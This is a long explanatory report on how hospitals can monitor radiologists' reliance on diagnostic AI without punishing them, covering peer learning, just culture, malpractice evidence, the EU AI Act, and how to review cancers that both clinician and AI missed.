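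Live warnings about speed are harder to justify in radiology than in colonoscopy. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes an AI system that alerts endoscopists when they withdraw the colonoscope too fast. Endoscopists must inspect the whole bowel lining in every colonoscopy, so a speed limit makes some sense. Radiologists can safely clear some X-rays in seconds, so warnings on these would soon become a nuisance.

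If follow-up reveals a missed cancer, the patient's doctor needs to know at once. The radiologist should hear about it from a colleague within days, without waiting for the next feedback sheet. Feedback on patterns can wait until there are enough cases. Becker's ASC's *Monthly gastroenterologist feedback positively impacts colonoscopy quality* reports that monthly feedback improved results among 16 Mayo Clinic endoscopists and quarterly feedback did not. But the monthly feedback seems to have followed the quarterly phase, so the improvement may partly reflect the earlier reports or growing experience.

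Monthly reports are feasible in colonoscopy because a laboratory can soon confirm whether a polyp was an adenoma. For lung nodules, a monthly sheet would consist mostly of unresolved cases. A sheet every six months, covering X-rays taken at least nine months earlier, would include more resolved cases. The department could skip a sheet if it had nothing new to tell Dr M.

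## Keeping monitoring data from being used to punish

Dr M's feedback sheet lists two cancers she missed and how many seconds she spent on each X-ray. She and a colleague can learn from it, but a manager could also use it at a disciplinary hearing, and a patient's lawyer could show it to a jury.

Punitive use means basing discipline, pay, credentialing, public ranking or litigation on data that a hospital gathered for learning. (Credentialing is the hospital's decision about which work a clinician may do there.) A hospital can forbid its managers to use the data in these ways, but it can't stop a patient from suing, and it should tell staff so before it collects any data.

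### How fear spoils the data

At a session of the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, some attendees worried that a recorded disagreement with AI could count against a radiologist (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). Hugh Harvey, a radiologist and NHS consultant, replied that trends matter more than single cases. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, he said, the department has an AI problem, but if only one does, "maybe you have a problem with that radiologist".

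This is a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but the outlier may be the best reader in the department. If her colleagues accept every output, she stands out because she disagrees, and she is also the only one catching the AI's errors. Or she may disagree more often because fewer of her patients have the disease, so more of the AI's flags are false. The department has to review her cases to know why she differs.

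A radiologist who fears being punished over monitoring data can stop submitting her own misses to teaching meetings. She can also write her report as usual without clicking the button that records a disagreement, so the vendor never learns that the AI made a false mark. Following the AI to protect herself is worse for patients, because her report will be wrong whenever the AI is, and the error won't show up in an audit that compares the two.

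Harvey estimated that radiologists see discrepancies in as many as 5% to 10% of AI results, many of them harmless, yet very few appear in published safety data. Fear may explain part of this gap, but Harvey thought inconvenience mattered more, since some vendors expect a busy radiologist to search the documentation for an email address to report a problem. Another speaker, Sergey Morozov, described a pilot project to let radiologists reject AI findings in their image-viewing software, and stressed that someone has to check the rejected findings.

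Radiologists feared lawsuits before AI. An educational abstract from the American Roentgen Ray Society (ARRS, 2024) cites surveys in which 40.2% of US radiologists had faced a lawsuit in their careers, compared with 31% of all physicians. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imagers in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. The paper also discusses the stress of false positives from AI, which some institutions store permanently with the images.

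### From scored peer review to peer learning

Radiology departments used peer review to check radiologists' work long before they had AI to monitor. In traditional peer review, a radiologist rereads a sample of colleagues' finished examinations and scores any discrepancy, and administrators use the scores to judge competence. Haas, Mogel and Attaya (2020), in *Peer learning on a shoe string*, report that in earlier studies peer review identified very few discrepancies, and radiologists saw little value in it and thought it harmed their working relationships.

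Many departments have therefore moved to peer learning, reviewing colleagues' cases for teaching and improvement without scoring the individual. RSNA's *The Value of Peer Learning for Radiologists Across the Globe* describes how it usually works. Radiologists submit cases, and good calls are as welcome as errors. A peer learning leader decides which cases others could learn from, and the group discusses those without being told whose they were.

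In the United Kingdom, 97% of hospitals hold Radiology Events and Learning Meetings (REALMs) to discuss cases. Organisers anonymise the cases and circulate the lessons afterwards. In an American College of Radiology survey with more than 1,000 respondents, 53% said they used peer learning, though people interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. At the University of Toronto, radiologists submit one or two cases a month, and 67% to 93% of one 36-member division take part each month.

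Haas and colleagues evaluated a low-cost peer learning programme in a Californian group of 24 radiologists. Once a month, volunteers showed cases to their colleagues by video over lunch. They hid the patients' details, did not say who had read the case and kept no records. They covered an estimated 8 to 15 cases in an hour, and the programme cost about $3,300 a year, not counting the radiologists' time. In a survey after 21 months, 80% of respondents rated peer learning above peer review for educational value, a supportive environment and freedom from punishment and blame. But only 10 of 22 radiologists answered, and Haas and colleagues acknowledge that these were probably the regular attenders.

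*Peer learning in emergency radiology* (2022) describes a programme at an academic hospital that looked for cases by checking earlier imaging. Of the cases chosen for discussion, 46% were perceptual errors and 17% were great calls. The programme detected errors better than peer review had, and every participant preferred it for learning.

Both evaluations rely heavily on participants' opinions, and neither measured whether radiologists went on to miss fewer findings. They provide stronger evidence that people will discuss their mistakes in such a setting than that these discussions improve their reading. The discussions are still valuable to a department that monitors AI, because its logs don't record why a radiologist accepted or rejected an output.

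Anonymity also has a drawback. In the Californian group, a radiologist who missed the meeting might never learn that colleagues had discussed her error. With a private feedback sheet like Dr M's, she would learn of it anyway. The group can then discuss the same case at the meeting, with the AI's output shown, so that everyone else learns from it.

### Just culture and three readers

One goal of Canada's peer learning guidelines is a just culture, an approach to safety that bases the response on the person's behaviour rather than the resulting harm. The version best known in healthcare comes from David Marx, an American safety consultant, who distinguished human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness.

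A human error is an unintended slip or lapse. The employer supports the person and looks for causes in the equipment or working conditions. At-risk behaviour is a choice whose danger the person doesn't recognise or wrongly believes is justified, such as a shortcut that has never caused trouble. The employer should coach the person and remove whatever rewards the shortcut. Recklessness is a conscious decision to disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, for which discipline is appropriate.

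Suppose a radiologist reads a mammogram with normal care and misses a cancer that the AI also failed to mark. A useful test is whether a competent colleague might have done the same. The typical reader in the Nottingham eye-tracking study missed most such cancers when using AI, so the answer is yes. The miss is human error, even if the patient dies. The department should support her, use the case for teaching and check whether the AI's display makes such misses more likely.

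A second radiologist has stopped opening some of the images in scans that the AI marks as normal. She has done this for months, nobody has complained, and her manager has praised her speed. This is at-risk behaviour. A log showing that she never opened a set of images is much stronger evidence than a short viewing time, although the department should check that she did not read them on another workstation. Her colleague should explain how many cancers the AI misses and agree with her that she will open every image. If the rota leaves too little time for that, the department has to change it. If she has enough time and keeps skipping images after the warning, her behaviour becomes reckless.

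The third radiologist has to record an opinion before seeing the AI's output. Instead, he waits for the output, copies it into the box for his first opinion and signs a statement that he read the scan unaided. The department should first establish that he knew what he was signing, because if a report template inserts the statement automatically, the template may be at fault. If he knew, he deliberately falsified a review, and the department should send the matter to its ordinary disciplinary process even if every report was correct.

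The three cases would be hard to sort by outcome, because the radiologist who least deserves punishment is the only one whose patient is known to have been harmed. Hindsight also makes sorting them harder. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how obvious an abnormality looks to a jury once someone has pointed it out.

### Lawsuits over fast reading

Patients' lawyers already use viewing times. Stempniak's *$2M settlement after subpoena of radiologist's keystrokes finds lax CT reading* describes a 64-year-old Florida man on blood thinners who hit his head in January 2015. A radiologist saw no brain bleeding on his CT scans, and the hospital discharged him. His condition worsened, a second hospital found massive bleeding, and he died the next day.

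In a lawsuit described in the ACR Bulletin (2020), a family's lawyers subpoenaed a record of a radiologist's keystrokes. It showed that he had spent 6 minutes and 27 seconds on 691 images, or 0.56 seconds per image. One of the lawyers called that pace "insanity". The parties settled for $2 million a few days before the trial, so no jury considered the argument.

Radiology Business' *Criticisms over teleradiologist’s quick CT read convince jury to OK $15.5M malpractice* reports a similar case that a jury heard in Georgia. A 74-year-old man fell down stairs in 2018. A radiologist working remotely from Thailand called the scan of his spine normal, a doctor removed his neck brace, and the man lost the use of his arms and legs. An audit log indicated that the radiologist had read two of the CT scans in about five minutes. The family's lawyer contrasted this with a New Zealand study in which radiologists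 took more than 15 minutes on average. The jury awarded $15.5 million. Speed was only part of the evidence, because a later report by another radiologist had described possible fractures.

Neither account mentions AI, but a hospital that monitors reliance on AI would hold more data of this kind. If the log also showed that the AI had classified the scan as normal, a lawyer could argue that the radiologist had relied on the software instead of reading the scan.

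Radiologists reply that less than a second per image is normal expert practice. In *Is it medical negligence to interpret an image quickly?*, Morton describes a calculation by Stephen Waite and colleagues. To reach a typical annual workload for private practice, a radiologist reading only abdominal and pelvic CTs would have to read about 34 a day. At an average of 679 images per CT examination, that is about 23,000 images a day. Seven hours of uninterrupted reading would allow 1.1 seconds per image, or 0.86 seconds after subtracting 90 minutes for phone calls, consultations and breaks.

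The calculation shows that the pace is common, which matters in court because the law compares a doctor with reasonably careful colleagues. A common pace can still be unsafe if the typical workload is too heavy. The better argument is that dividing the total time by the number of images doesn't reflect how radiologists read a scan. The ACR Bulletin explains that they scroll through a CT like a film, watching for something that changes, and often view two or more planes at once. *Dissonance Between Law Courts and the Science of Visual Perception*, which recounts two such lawsuits, likewise argues that treating reading speed as evidence of negligence misunderstands how radiologists perceive images.

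The ACR Bulletin cites a study in which five radiologists made more major misses when they read faster than their usual pace. Five readers are very few, but the result fits the case for comparing a reader's speed only with her own. Health Imaging's *Radiologists, imaging societies should bone up on the ‘science of visual perception’* reports a claim that goes too far, that time per image is a personal attribute with "no bearing on the quality of clinical care". The Health Imaging report is more convincing about juries, which have no standard for judging whether a reading took long enough and may assume that the time matters simply because a lawyer has shown it to them.

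### What mock jurors think of disagreement with AI

Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers describe invented cases to members of the public. Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran one such experiment with 1,334 US adults, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and in a summary by the software vendor AZmed. In one version, a radiologist misses a brain bleed and the patient sues. *Seven Key Questions on AI, Liability and the Shifting Standard of Care* (Hall, 2026) gives the result for a comparison group whose case involved no AI.

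| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist missed the bleed without AI | 56% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged it and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |
| The AI flagged it, and jurors learned that half of its flags are false | 49% |

The radiologist fared slightly better when the AI's finding matched hers and 17 percentage points worse when it did not. The pattern was similar for a missed lung cancer, where 79% sided with the patient if the AI had flagged the cancer and 64% if it had not.

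These results give radiologists a reason to follow the AI to protect themselves legally. A radiologist gets no legal benefit from correctly rejecting a false flag, because nobody sues, but if she rejects a correct one, the log will help the patient's lawyer. Accepting a doubtful flag is safer for her, though the patient may then have an unnecessary scan. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* and adds that everyone pays for the extra tests.

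The results also give hospitals a reason to monitor the AI's accuracy, because a radiologist can tell a jury how often the tool's flags are false only if someone has measured it. A figure measured at the hospital would be more persuasive than the vendor's.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment by the same group, which tested whether the order of work matters. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain CT as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered irreversible brain damage. Depending on the version, the radiologist interpreted the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result (single read), or first without the AI and then again with it (double read).

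In the single-read group, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-read group (p = 0.0002). The difference is about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). The double-read version included both a second look and an opinion formed before seeing the AI's result, so the experiment can't show which one jurors gave credit for.

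A department also needs a saved first opinion to measure reliance. But the radiologist in the experiment gave the same answer both times, so it didn't test how jurors would react if he had spotted the bleed unaided and then dropped it because the AI didn't flag it. A saved first opinion would reveal that change of mind, which might count heavily against him. Reading twice also takes longer. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein leaves it to each practice to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

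Participants in these experiments read a short summary on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Most claims also settle before trial, although lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

German courts rely on experts they appoint themselves. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The study repeated a US experiment with 2,000 adults from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to Germany. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on chemotherapy dose, and rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

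German physicians gave doctors who chose a non-standard dose an average rating of about 6.1 when the AI had recommended that dose and 5.3 when the doctor had chosen the same dose against the AI's advice. US adults gave average ratings of 5.2 and 4.7, while German adults' ratings did not differ significantly between the two cases. Medical training evidently doesn't remove the idea that the AI's support makes a decision more reasonable, although even the doctors who went against the AI scored above the midpoint of the scale.

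### Which records a court can obtain

Nearly every US state has a law that protects hospital peer review committees' records from disclosure in malpractice suits. The details vary, but protection often depends on whether the committee is formally constituted and keeps its records confidential. Federal courts don't always apply these laws to claims under federal law, such as discrimination claims.

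The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 adds federal protection for analyses that a hospital prepares within a designated safety system and reports to a listed patient safety organisation. It also forbids the hospital from taking action against an employee for reporting in good faith. The protection doesn't cover the medical record or information that exists separately from the safety system, even if the hospital sends a copy to the safety organisation.

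Dr M's feedback sheet could therefore qualify for protection if her hospital had set up the process correctly. The X-ray, her report, the AI's output and the software's log of her viewing time probably would not, because the hospital creates them in the ordinary course of its work. The keystroke record in Florida was this kind of evidence. State law can weaken the protection further. Florida's constitution has given patients a right to records of adverse medical incidents since 2004, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the federal act doesn't override it.

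England has no equivalent general privilege for quality reviews. A hospital can usually withhold only documents it prepared mainly for litigation or legal advice, which excludes teaching records. Departments everywhere should get local legal advice before promising confidentiality and write feedback assuming that a stranger may read it. A comment such as "Missed; 2 of 6 colleagues found it" is accurate and more useful than "careless", which is an opinion that a lawyer could quote in court.

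Deleting the logs doesn't solve the problem, because a hospital generally has to preserve relevant records once it expects a claim, and a court may assume that any records it destroys would have hurt the hospital's case. Hall reports that Christoph Wald and colleagues, writing in the American College of Radiology's journal, see growing reasons to preserve AI outputs, software versions and audit logs. These records can also help the radiologist, for example by showing that the AI's result arrived after she signed her report.

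### What EU law requires

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act sets out the duties of deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system, when the Act classes the system as high-risk. A hospital using such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system operates and keep any automatically generated logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it.

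Using monitoring data to punish clinicians can undermine the requirement that they have the authority to overrule the AI. If a hospital penalises a radiologist every time she wrongly overrides the AI, she does not have that authority in practice.

The duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026.

| System | Duties apply from |
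|---|---|
| Listed uses in Annex III, including employment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Most diagnostic AI falls under the rules for medical devices, so these duties apply to it from August 2028. An AI system that evaluates the radiologists themselves would count as an employment use, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the Annex III systems. A hospital that bought software to score its staff's reliance on AI could therefore face these duties eight months earlier for that software than for the diagnostic tool. A simple count of overrides in a spreadsheet is probably not an AI system.

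The duties do not apply to products already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly, although products intended for public authorities must comply by 2030. A private clinic could therefore keep using an unchanged tool without ever becoming subject to the duties. The amendment also lets the Commission relax some requirements where device law gives equal protection, but not those in Article 26. The dates or the framework could still change, because a pending revision of the device rules would make those rules the main framework for AI in medical devices (Taylor Wessing, 2026).

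Hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although since the amendment they no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

EU data protection law also applies now, whether or not the hospital uses AI to analyse the data. Viewing times and overrides linked to a named radiologist are her personal data. The hospital needs a legal basis for collecting them, must tell her what they are for, and may not later use them for a purpose incompatible with the original one. She can ask for a copy. Her consent is rarely a sound legal basis, because an employee may not feel free to refuse her employer.

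### Safeguards and the threshold for escalation

A written policy can turn the promise not to punish into rules that staff can check. The rules below are illustrative.

| Safeguard | Possible rule | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Only the clinician, a colleague she has agreed to and one quality analyst can see her named data | A court can order disclosure |
| Aggregation | Managers see results only for groups of eight or more | Managers may recognise the habits of the only night reader |
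| Retention periods | Delete named viewing times after six months and named decisions after 18 | The hospital must suspend deletion if it expects a claim |
| Consent to uses | Staff agree to a list of uses, and any new use needs a new agreement | Agreement doesn't replace a legal basis |
| Escalation threshold | The policy states what evidence sends a case to formal review, and who decides | A threshold can miss unsafe readers |

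The two retention periods differ because the data have different uses. Dr M's sheet covers X-rays taken at least nine months earlier, so a department that deleted her decisions after six months would lose them before it knew whether she was right. Her viewing times are weak evidence even when recent, and keeping them for years is mostly useful to lawyers. If she needs the times for a particular case, the analyst can copy them onto the sheet before deleting the rest.

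The escalation threshold needs the most thought because it is the only point at which data gathered for learning can lead to discipline. Staff should see the threshold before monitoring begins. Whatever the statistics show, a case should go straight to formal review if there is evidence that a clinician falsified a record, worked while impaired by alcohol or drugs, or continued an unsafe practice after a warning.

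The threshold for patterns in the data has to allow for chance, and the 95% range is too narrow for a large department. Suppose 40 radiologists with identical habits each see 100 AI flags, and the expected override rate is 20%. If the department used a threshold of three standard deviations (a rate below 8% or above 32%), it would still pick out one of them by chance in roughly one round in ten. But a radiologist whose true rate was 30% would cross this stricter threshold only about three times in ten.

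Crossing the limit should therefore lead to a case review, with no presumption of fault. Reviewers from outside the department could reread a sample of her scans mixed with her colleagues', with names, AI outputs and original reports removed. If her errors are no more frequent or serious than her colleagues', the department takes no further action, and it may have learned that she is better than the AI. If her errors are clearly worse, the head of department opens a formal process, which gathers its own evidence and gives her a chance to respond.

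Peer learning is designed to spare people blame, but on its own it can also shelter unsafe clinicians. If meetings hide names and keep no records, nobody can notice that the same radiologist made six of the errors discussed, and people who never volunteer a case may be the ones with the most to hide. Haas and colleagues accepted this and kept scored peer review alongside their meetings. A committee graded a random 2% of examinations, and any "major opportunity for improvement" went to the chief of radiology, who could draw up an improvement plan and monitor the radiologist.

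The objection has a similar answer in a just culture, which keeps discipline for recklessness and requires people to change unsafe habits. Punishing errors more widely would not necessarily expose more of the dangerous clinicians, since they have the strongest reasons to hide their mistakes. This is plausible but untested, because neither peer learning evaluation compared how many unsafe radiologists each approach identified. A department that adopts peer learning should keep some random checks that don't depend on anyone volunteering a case.

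Keeping monitoring data confidential must not delay care. If a department finds that a radiologist has been skipping images the AI marked as normal, other radiologists have to reread those images and contact any patient with a missed finding, whatever the department decides to do about the radiologist.

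## Reviewing cases that both the clinician and the AI missed

When a patient turns out to have a cancer that a radiologist did not report, the department has to work out what happened before it can decide what to change. If the radiologist was using AI decision support, there are four main possibilities. (In the table, a silent AI is one that displayed no mark on the finding.)

| Kind of miss | What happened | Joint miss? |
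|---|---|---|
| Independent | The AI was silent, and the clinician would have missed the finding anyway | Yes |
| Induced | The AI was silent, and the clinician searched less or dropped a suspicion because of it | Yes |
| Dismissed flag | The AI marked the finding, and the clinician rejected the mark | No |
| Overruled | The clinician saw the finding, and a later step, such as a consensus meeting, decided against acting on it | No |

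The records should already contain some trace of a finding if the AI flagged it and the clinician dismissed the flag, or if the clinician reported it and was overruled.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI gave the first opinion on a mammogram and a human reader gave the second. The readers dismissed a small number of correct AI findings. But their odds of correcting a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI as when it came from a colleague, so dismissing a few correct findings may be a side effect of useful scepticism.

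Overruled findings can be common. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 interval cancers from eastern Switzerland, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screen. The original readers had taken 31 of the 119 mammograms (26%) to a consensus meeting, compared with about 10% of all mammograms in the programme. Sixteen of the women had further tests, which found no cancer. The researchers did not have the later diagnostic images, so they could not confirm that the readers had been worried about the right spot. But where the readers had seen the tumour, advice to look more carefully would not have helped.

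Reviewers also have to check where the AI put its mark. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) ran an AI on the screening images of 46 Norwegian interval cancers. The AI gave 27 of them an intermediate or high score, but in 11 of those its highest-scoring mark was not on the cancer. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* covers 18 interval cancers in women with previous breast surgery or biopsy clips. The AI gave 10 of them a raised score but marked the wrong region in 7 of those. If a log stored only one score per examination, such cases would look like flags that the clinician dismissed, although the AI had not located the tumour.

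### Why disagreement cannot reveal a joint miss

A common way to look for missed findings is to compare the report with the AI's output. *Cross-Check QA* (Chekmeyan, Baccei and Garwood, 2023) describes a system that did this for more than 111,000 CT scans. It triggered a manual review when the AI had flagged a scan, the report was negative and the radiologist had not viewed the AI's output. Only 46 scans met these criteria, and 26 of them contained a missed finding.

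When the clinician and the AI both miss a finding, the report and the AI output are both negative, so the case can never trigger a review that depends on disagreement between them. Better software for reading the reports would not help, because there is no disagreement to detect.

Joint misses also inflate the AI's measured sensitivity when a department treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer, the usual method among the radiologists Chow and colleagues interviewed. Suppose 100 patients have cancer and the AI marks 85 of them. A radiologist reading independently reports 80 of those 85, plus 10 of the 15 that the AI missed. Judged against her reports, the AI found 80 of 90 cancers, or 89%. If she instead sees the AI's output and drops those 10 findings because it didn't mark them, her reports contain only the 80 cancers that the AI also marked. Its measured sensitivity rises to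 100%, although its true sensitivity is still 85%.

### Sources that can find joint misses

To find a joint miss, a department needs information that neither the clinician nor the AI had at the time. Later scans are the most obvious source. In the Dutch study *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, two screening radiologists independently reviewed the earlier mammograms of every woman whose cancer was found at a later screening round. Such reviews find slow-growing tumours, but only after two years or more.

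Interval cancers appear sooner, but the screening service may not hear about them. A woman with a new lump usually goes to a clinic for patients with symptoms, and the service may not learn of her cancer unless the clinic passes on the diagnosis. Under the English guidance *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour*, clinics should do so in time for a review within six months. Detection also depends on which women have other tests. Of the 18 interval cancers in women with previous surgery or clips, 8 were lumps that could be felt, 9 were found on extra MRI scans for women at high risk, and 1 was found by chance on a chest CT.

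Pathology can reveal a cancer that no scan has shown, but reviewers may still be unable to judge whether it was visible. Two of the Norwegian cancers were found in tissue that surgeons had removed in breast reductions. Moshina and colleagues had to exclude them because there was no record of where in the breast the tumours had been.

Complaints can alert a hospital to serious harm, though many harmed patients never learn about the miss. At Leeds Teaching Hospitals, cases from formal complaints or investigations can go to the radiologists' teaching meeting, sometimes at the patient's request, but nothing from the meeting can be passed to a complaint or investigation. Koo and Smith (2019), in *Does learning from mistakes have to be painful?*, call this an "absolute division". Cases that staff volunteer are also useful, but they reflect staff interests. Among the 632 cases that Koo and Smith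 sorted by theme, melanoma was over-represented because it was the chair's specialty.

Random re-reading doesn't depend on harm, complaints or volunteers, but for rare findings it requires a huge amount of work. According to the English guidance *Breast screening* (2024), about 3 in every 1,000 women screened later have an interval cancer, and most readers would have detected about 7% of those cancers on the earlier mammogram. That is roughly one clear miss in 4,800 examinations. Another 13% had changes too subtle for most readers, and including them brings the figure to one in 1,700. A service that re-read 1,000 random mammograms a year might wait almost five years for its first clear miss. (The true yield would be a little higher, because some missed cancers come to light only at the next round.)

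### A second AI and the liver-lesion study

Software can make re-reading much more efficient. Ridley's *AI speeds up peer review by flagging potential missed reads* describes a study by Sarah Thomas of Duke University and colleagues. CT scans for pulmonary embolism also show part of the liver, where a radiologist looking for clots can overlook a suspicious lesion. The researchers used one program to look for liver lesions in a month of these scans from a teleradiology company, and another to check whether the report mentioned one.

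The software identified 136 possible misses among 2,573 scans (the article also gives the total as 2,753). Two abdominal radiologists reviewed all 136, with a third to settle disagreements, and confirmed 13 misses, about 0.5% of the scans. They reviewed about 10 scans for each confirmed miss. Thomas and colleagues estimate that finding one miss without AI would require reviewing at least 66 scans.

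Finding those 13 misses by re-reading every scan would have meant reading about 198 scans per miss. The more cautious figure of 66 scans per miss assumes that there were about 39 misses that month and that the software overlooked two-thirds of them. Nobody knows the real number of misses, because the radiologists reviewed only the scans that the software had picked out.

This is also a comparison between an AI and a report. Because the software ran only after the original process, it could find lesions that process had missed. If the radiologists had already been using that software for liver lesions, running it again would have given the same results and revealed no joint misses. The checking AI therefore has to be different from the one in daily use. Chow and colleagues describe one such proposal, to compare the installed model's predictions with those of two similar models and look for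 differences.

A second AI product may have the same weaknesses as the first. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 breast cancers that either AI or human readers missed, but not both. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. If AI products commonly miss small cancers, a second product could miss many of the same ones. Each added product also creates false alerts for someone to review, so a department might run the second one on a sample of old scans a few times a year instead of on every scan.

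### What reviews of interval cancers have found

Breast screening programmes have the most experience of tracing cancers back to earlier images. The table compares the English figures with those from the Norwegian and Swiss reviews and from a US review, *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025).

| Country | Interval cancers | Clear miss | Subtle signs | No visible cancer or no reason for recall | Other |
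|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | About 3 per 1,000 women screened | 7% | 13% | 80% | |
| Norway | 46 | 17% | 42% | 41% | |
| United States | 148 | 17% | 48% | 30% | 5% technical error |
| Switzerland | 119 | 31%, clear and subtle together | | 69% | |

The percentages are weak evidence of which country has the better readers, because countries differ in their equipment, their definitions and the time between screens, which ranges from one to three years. Even within England, *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme* counts the full 20% of cancers that showed some visible sign as false negatives, while *Breast screening* uses that term only for the 7%. A national survey also found that screening units classified their cases differently.

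Reviewers are also more likely to find an old image suspicious when they know the diagnosis and the tumour's location. The Norwegian reviewers had this information from the start, whereas the Swiss reviewers did not know which mammograms had preceded a cancer.

In all three studies, the researchers ran the AI on the old images. Of the 8 clear misses in Norway, the AI marked the right place in 5. In the other 3, it would not have helped the readers and might have reassured them. In the US review, the AI flagged 90% of the examinations with a reading error, but it correctly located only 35% to 68% of visible cancers, depending on the type. These results suggest how many misses an AI might prevent, but they cannot show how seeing no flag from the AI affects a reader.

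To study cancers that both the reader and the AI missed, researchers need to review interval cancers from screening in which readers used AI, and such reviews are hard to find. The best prospect is MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). In Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, said her team was studying which of the interval cancers readers had missed and whether they were visible in retrospect.

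Lång's team also plans to run the AI on the control group's mammograms. This could be even more informative, because the researchers could identify cancers with low AI scores in both groups and compare how often readers missed them with and without the AI's output. However, MASAI used low scores to send mammograms to one reader instead of two, so extra misses in the AI group could result from the AI not flagging the cancer or from the lack of a second reader.

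### How many joint misses does the AI's silence cause?

Readers in the Nottingham study found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed when they read unaided, but only 39% when they read with the AI. At those rates, if an AI missed 100 of 1,000 cancers, readers would miss 29 of those 100 when working alone and 61 when they could see that the AI had not flagged them.

share of joint misses due to the AI's silence = (61 − 29) ÷ 61 = 52%

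So about half of the 61 joint misses are induced and the rest are independent, but no review can establish which are which. The department knows what the radiologist did with the AI on her screen, but not what she would have done on the same day without it. Asking her to read the image again wouldn't settle this, because people sometimes give different answers on a second reading regardless of the AI.

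The calculation assumes that the AI's failure to flag a cancer never helps a reader to find it. If it occasionally did, for instance because a reader distrusted the tool and looked harder, more than 32 of the misses would have to be caused by the missing flags to produce the same total.

Blind re-reading can narrow the odds for a particular case. If a fraction *m* of similar readers miss the cancer without AI, and no more than 100% can miss it with AI, then:

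chance that the silence caused the miss ≤ 1 − *m*

The chance that the AI's failure to flag the cancer made a difference is no higher than the share of colleagues who find the cancer unaided. If only 2 in 10 find it, the AI's failure probably made no difference. If 9 in 10 find it, the failure may well have mattered, but a phone call or the reader's fatigue may have too.

The Nottingham rates come from a test set, and the effect may be different in ordinary screening. If the increase were 10 percentage points instead of 32, joint misses would rise from 29 to 39, and about a quarter of them would be due to the AI's silence. A department should treat "about half" as an illustration and measure the effect on its own readers if it can.

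On these figures, a manager who disciplines a radiologist for over-reliance after a joint miss would be wrong about as often as right. The radiologist can't prove that the software misled her either. The department can reduce induced misses for everyone, for example by changing how the screen presents a negative result. Action against an individual needs separate evidence, which the department can judge by the just culture approach.

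### The review procedure

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that radiologists who know the outcome may underestimate how difficult the original diagnosis was. Much of the procedure below is meant to keep the outcome from reviewers for as long as possible.

The department should first preserve the AI's version, threshold, display settings, original output and timestamps. Today's version may give a different answer from last year's, or none. In Switzerland, the AI could not analyse 123 of 242 old mammograms because they came from incompatible machines. The threshold matters because the AI may have detected something without displaying it. The software in the Norwegian study displayed only regions that scored above 42 out of 100. If the hospital saves records only after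 a bad outcome, hindsight determines which cases are kept, and reviewers will have no ordinary cases for comparison. The hospital should therefore keep the same records for a sample of normal cases.

Next, colleagues re-read the original images without AI and without knowing the outcome. *Breast screening* requires at least two independent reviewers, who see the earlier images available at the time but not the mammograms taken at diagnosis. The person who made the original decision should not be a reviewer. The department mixes in normal cases, as it does for the difficulty ratings on Dr M's sheet.

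The Swiss review shows that mixing in normal cases only partly reduces hindsight bias. Its reviewers received 242 interval cancers and 90 normal mammograms, so nearly three-quarters of the set were cancers. In 82 of the 119 cases analyzed, they eventually agreed that there was no reason to recall the woman. Yet 51% of those 82 mammograms had initially been rated suspicious by at least one reviewer, compared with 9% at the original screening. Part of the increase came from having three readers instead of two, but the reviewers probably also looked harder than readers do in routine screening. A set of mostly normal cases would be better.

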